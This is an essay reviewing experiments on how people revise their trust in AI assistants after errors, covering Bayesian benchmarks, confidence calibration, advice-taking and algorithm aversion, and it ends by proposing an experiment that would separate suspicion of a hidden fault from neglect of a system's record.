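Someone who loses trust because they suspect a fault should behave differently from someone who has forgotten the system's record. They should react more strongly to errors that are far more common in faulty systems than in sound ones, such as a wrong total from an assistant that is supposed to use a calculator. They should recover faster if the suspected fault would cause frequent errors than if it would cause only occasional ones. Once an inspection or a credible explanation has ruled out the fault, the error should hardly affect their trust.

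Recent experiments on people using AI provide some evidence on these predictions, although none of them set out to test them.

### People moved about half as far as the benchmark

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how people's estimates of an AI's accuracy changed from one answer to the next. They recruited 240 American adults for three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The AI gave ten scripted answers in each task and was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each time, participants chose whether to rely on the AI, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

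The researchers compared these estimates with a Beta model. Before each task, they asked participants how likely the AI was to be right, and how that estimate would change after one correct answer or one wrong one. Suppose someone says 80%, rising to 82% after a correct answer and falling to 72% after a wrong one. These answers fit a Beta prior equivalent to nine earlier observations. The model then predicts that the estimate will fall by 8 points if the AI's first answer is wrong, and that later errors will have less effect.

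On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. The slope was 0.52, where 1 would match Bayes' rule, and it stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 when the researchers treated inconsistent answers differently. For the first answer in a task, the benchmark is the person's own forecast, so people seem to have reacted less than they had expected to.

This average shows no general collapse of trust, but it is weak evidence about how people react to rare errors, because each participant saw 12 wrong answers out of 30. Only one of those came from the task where the AI was 90% accurate, and it came after at most nine correct answers on that task.

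Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as a departure from rational updating because the tasks were unrelated. But a user who thinks an AI's abilities are linked has some reason to carry beliefs over.

### A suspected fault would change the benchmark

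The Beta benchmark can't show whether people who suspected a fault reacted correctly, because the opening questions don't reveal that suspicion. If someone updates consistently and thinks the AI's accuracy is fixed, their answers to those questions will always fit some Beta prior, even when they have a mixture in mind, because the two models' predictions only start to differ later.

Suppose a participant thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is sound and right 95% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is faulty and right 40% of the time. They would start with an 89.5% estimate that the AI's next answer will be right, and expect to move to 92.5% after a correct answer or 63.6% after a wrong one. The Beta prior that fits these three estimates is equivalent to about 2.5 observations. The table shows how far the next error should lower the participant's estimate.

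| Answers so far | Fall under the Beta benchmark | Fall under the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 14 points | 20 points |
| Five correct | 11 points | 0.9 points |

Someone who moved half as far as the Beta benchmark would react too little to a second early error, moving 7 points instead of 20. The same person would react about six times too much to an error after five correct answers, because they should have almost ruled out the fault by then. A slope of 0.52 could therefore reflect either underreaction or overreaction. If the participant thought the AI might change between answers, a larger reaction to the error after five correct answers would be justified.

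### Most estimates did not move at all

The average also combines estimates that changed with estimates that didn't. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data from the same 240 people and found that 67.3% of estimates were identical to the one before. The overall slope in this analysis was 0.494, but it was 0.949 among the estimates that changed.

The second figure does not prove that people follow Bayes' rule whenever they update. Suppose the benchmark calls for a fall of 4 points after each error, but a person's belief falls by only 2. If they move the slider 4 points after every second error, they will match the benchmark each time they move it, while learning at half the correct rate. Biswas and colleagues similarly warn that an unchanged estimate may reflect rounding or tiredness as well as an unchanged belief.

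Some people consistently failed to update their estimates. The researchers fitted several models to each person's ten estimates in each task, and a model with no updating fitted best in 233 of the 656 cases they could classify. It fitted best in all three tasks for 42 of the 240 participants, and in none of the tasks for 125. These labels are rough, because when the researchers simulated people who never updated, their method identified them correctly only 60% of the time.

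Leaving an estimate unchanged can be the right response. In the mixture example, a sixth correct answer should raise the estimate by less than a tenth of a point, too little to show on a scale from 0 to 100. But this doesn't explain the participants who never changed an estimate within any of the tasks. Their final estimates were off from the AI's true accuracy by an average of 29.5 points, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else.

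People were also more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they expected, and slightly more likely to do so after an error than after an equally surprising success. A learner looking for informative errors would behave roughly this way, but a simple dislike of errors would also produce the difference between errors and successes.

### Confident mistakes

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides better evidence that people adjust to how informative an outcome is. In the experiment, 200 people each watched 50 short animations of coloured dots. For each animation, participants saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer, then judged whether the answer was right. Both colours had the same number of dots, so participants could only go by the AI's confidence. They found out after each judgment whether they had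 been correct.

The AI was right half the time, but its confidence varied between groups. The overconfident AI typically reported about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. The underconfident AI typically reported 50% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to people's judgments. The model includes baseline trust, which raises or lowers a person's belief in the AI's answers at every level of confidence. After each answer, baseline trust changes by a learning rate multiplied by how surprising the outcome was.

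| AI | Learning rate after an error | Learning rate after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Underconfident | 0.14 | 0.51 |

At first, participants typically thought an answer reported with 50% confidence had about a 65% chance of being right. Suppose such a person is 90% sure of one of the overconfident AI's answers. If the answer is wrong, the 65% estimate falls to about 55%, and if it is right, the estimate rises only to about 66%. Most of this difference arises because an error surprises this person more than a correct answer does. Even with the lower learning rate of 0.29, the error would reduce the estimate to 59%.

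The reversal for the underconfident AI is harder to explain by a general tendency to give failures extra weight. People seem to have learned more from whichever outcome showed what was wrong with the AI's confidence, as the argument from diagnostic errors predicts. However, participants never reported their beliefs, and each learning rate was estimated across all 50 trials, so it does not measure the reaction to a first error. Errors were also as common as successes.

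In another group, the AI was more likely to be right when it was less confident. In this group, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Like everyone else, they had started out assuming that the AI was more likely to be right when it was confident. They may never have seriously considered that the opposite could be true, but the experiment did not test this.

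### When the AI contradicts a firm belief

Users often have to judge an AI's advice without finding out whether it was right. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The AI was right about 76% of the time. Telling about half the participants how accurate it was made little difference to how they revised.

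People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm belief. When they initially put the chance that a person was over 21 at 10% or less, and the AI said the person was over 21, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When initial estimates were closer to 50%, contradictory advice moved them by only about 8 percentage points.

A simple Bayesian calculation gives a very different pattern. The AI said "over 21" for 83% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. That answer should raise a 2.5% estimate that someone is over 21 to only 6.6%, but a 50% estimate to 73%. By this standard, people changed their estimates too much when they were confident and too little when they were unsure.

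That standard assumes that participants' first estimates were sound and that the AI's mistakes were unrelated to their own. Kovach and colleagues note that there is no single correct Bayesian answer without assumptions about how people think the advice arises. Participants could also have good reason to doubt their own judgment, since their first estimates were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time. If a participant suspects that their confidence is misplaced, then the AI contradicting them is evidence that their own judgment is faulty.

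The researchers also looked for a loss of trust after "obvious" mistakes by the AI. Because participants received no feedback, the researchers had to infer which advice had looked wrong to them. They counted rounds in which a participant's first estimate was at most 10% or at least 90%, the AI contradicted it, and the participant then changed it by no more than 5 points. They included a round only if the participant had changed an estimate at least once before. This gave 3,122 rounds from 264 people.

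| On the next photograph | After an apparent mistake | Otherwise | Difference with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant changed their estimate | 10.7% | 22.0% | −0.7 points (p = 0.184) |
| Average size of change | 4.9 points | 7.9 points | −0.4 points (p = 0.154) |
| Average movement towards the advice | 3.6 points | 7.1 points | −0.7 points (p = 0.021) |

In the raw figures, the AI's influence halved after one apparent mistake, but most of that drop disappears when the analysis compares each participant with themselves and controls for the round, the advice and the first estimate. Only the difference in movement towards the advice remains statistically significant. The raw drop is inflated because people who rarely change their estimates are also the most likely to ignore advice that contradicts them, so they account for many of the apparent mistakes.

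Participants may have been right to react only slightly. Those who knew that the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time had little reason to see one more mistake as a sign of a fault. Some of the apparent mistakes were probably correct advice that the participant wrongly rejected. The researchers waited until the end to ask participants how accurate they thought the AI was, so they could not see whether an apparent mistake had changed that belief.

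### Giving up on an AI after one error

The results so far show little sign of a collapse of trust, but people sometimes stop using an AI very early. *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2021) shows how this could happen without any prior bias against AI. In the experiment, 40 people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, 240 times. After each judgment they could ask an AI for advice. Their first answers were right 69% of the time and the AI was right 81% of the time, but they learned how good the AI was only when they asked.

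Participants asked for advice less often as the experiment went on. Some stopped after a few trials, while others kept asking throughout.

Kumar and colleagues model this as a bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options and learns about an option by trying it. The person has one Beta distribution for their own accuracy and another for the AI's. On each trial they compare the 90th percentiles of the two distributions, after subtracting 10 points from the AI's for the time and effort of using it. Comparing optimistic estimates like these is a common and nearly optimal strategy, and it leads the person to try an option they know little about.

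At the start, the person's optimistic estimate of their own accuracy is about 81%. Their estimate for the AI is almost 100%, or 90% after subtracting the cost of advice, so they ask for advice. If that advice is wrong, their estimate for the AI drops to about 31%, or 21% after the cost. Their estimate of their own accuracy never falls that low, so they never ask again and never discover that the AI is better than they are. One simulated participant gave up on the AI in this way.

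The result depends heavily on the prior. Kumar and colleagues set a and b to 0.1 for the AI, which they describe as having no belief about its performance. But this prior puts about 64% of its probability within one percentage point of 0% or 100% accuracy. The simulated person therefore starts out thinking the AI is probably either almost perfect or almost useless, much like someone who suspects a hidden fault. One error lowers the AI's expected accuracy from 50% to 8%.

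The same prior would not justify giving up over one error in a long good record. After 99 correct answers and one error, the person would still expect 98.9% accuracy and would keep asking. The model doesn't fit the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues well, because their participants saw the algorithm's forecasts without having to ask for them. It is also limited evidence about real behaviour, because its creators compared it with the data only in broad outline, and it can produce the same decline without any early errors if the advice doesn't seem worth the effort.

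### Beliefs about faults before the error

None of these studies asked people, before an error, how likely they thought the AI was to have a hidden fault or to change. This is the most important gap, because whether a loss of trust is justified depends largely on that earlier suspicion. Biswas and colleagues' opening questions came closest, but they were only about the AI's next answers. In the reanalysis, a "changepoint" model fitted some people's estimates well, but it describes a change in how strongly a person updates, not a belief that the AI has changed.

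The studies also did not test how people react to a rare error after a long good record. They did not vary how much harm an error could do, and participants were not told after an error that an inspection had ruled out a fault.

### An experiment to separate suspicion from neglect

A better experiment would give people different reasons to suspect a fault and show them the same record. Suppose participants use an AI for 150 short tasks and see the correct answer every time, whether or not they relied on the AI. The researchers tell everyone that a sound system errs on 1% of tasks and a faulty one on 30%. One group learns that one system in five is faulty from the start and that systems never change. The other group learns that every system starts out sound but has a 1% chance of becoming permanently faulty after each task.

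The table shows how a single error should change the predicted chance of failure on the next task.

| Group | Error after 5 successes | Error after 50 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fault from the start | from 2.2% to 17.5% | from 1.0% to 1.0% |
| Possible change | from 1.8% to 14.6% | from 2.0% to 16.1% |

Both groups should react sharply to an early error, but only the second should react sharply to a late one. In the first group, someone who forgot the 50 successes and went back to the original suspicion of one in five would put the chance of failure at 26.6%. If both groups lost the same amount of trust after a late error, that would be strong evidence that people neglect the record, or at least ignore what it can rule out. The researchers would not need to stage the errors, because about a third of each group would see their first error only after 50 or more successes.

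After every task, participants would estimate the chance that the system is now faulty and the chance that its next answer will be wrong. Their estimates just before the error would show where any misjudgment came from. A participant in the first group who still says 3% after 50 successes, then 48% after the error, has reacted correctly to the error but learned too little from the successes. One who says 0% before the error and 48% after it has overreacted to the error.

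The same experiment could test recovery. In the second group, ten successes after a late error should lower the predicted chance of failure from 16.1% to 2.9%. If a faulty system erred on only 10% of tasks, the error should raise the prediction to 6.0%, and ten successes should then lower it to 4.4%. The researchers could also inspect some of the systems after an error and tell participants the result. Participants who learn that the system is sound should again predict a 1% chance of failure. To test whether people recognise diagnostic errors, the researchers could add a second kind of error that sound and faulty systems make equally often, which should not change anyone's suspicion.

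Researchers could also apply Augenblick and Rabin's test to the first group's estimates of whether the system is faulty.

This would show whether people can make proper use of a suspicion that researchers give them, but not whether users of real products have good reason for their own suspicions. To find that out, researchers would have to question new users of a real assistant before they had seen it fail. They could ask how many of 1,000 similar assistants have a serious hidden fault, how often an update makes an assistant worse, and how often sound and faulty assistants make particular errors. Each user's answers would determine how far that user's trust should fall after an error. The supplier's records of faults and updates would help show whether the answers were realistic.

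Asking people about faults could itself make them suspicious. A second group, chosen at random, should therefore be asked about faults only after the first error. If this group lost much less trust than the others, the questions would have created some of the suspicion they were meant to measure.
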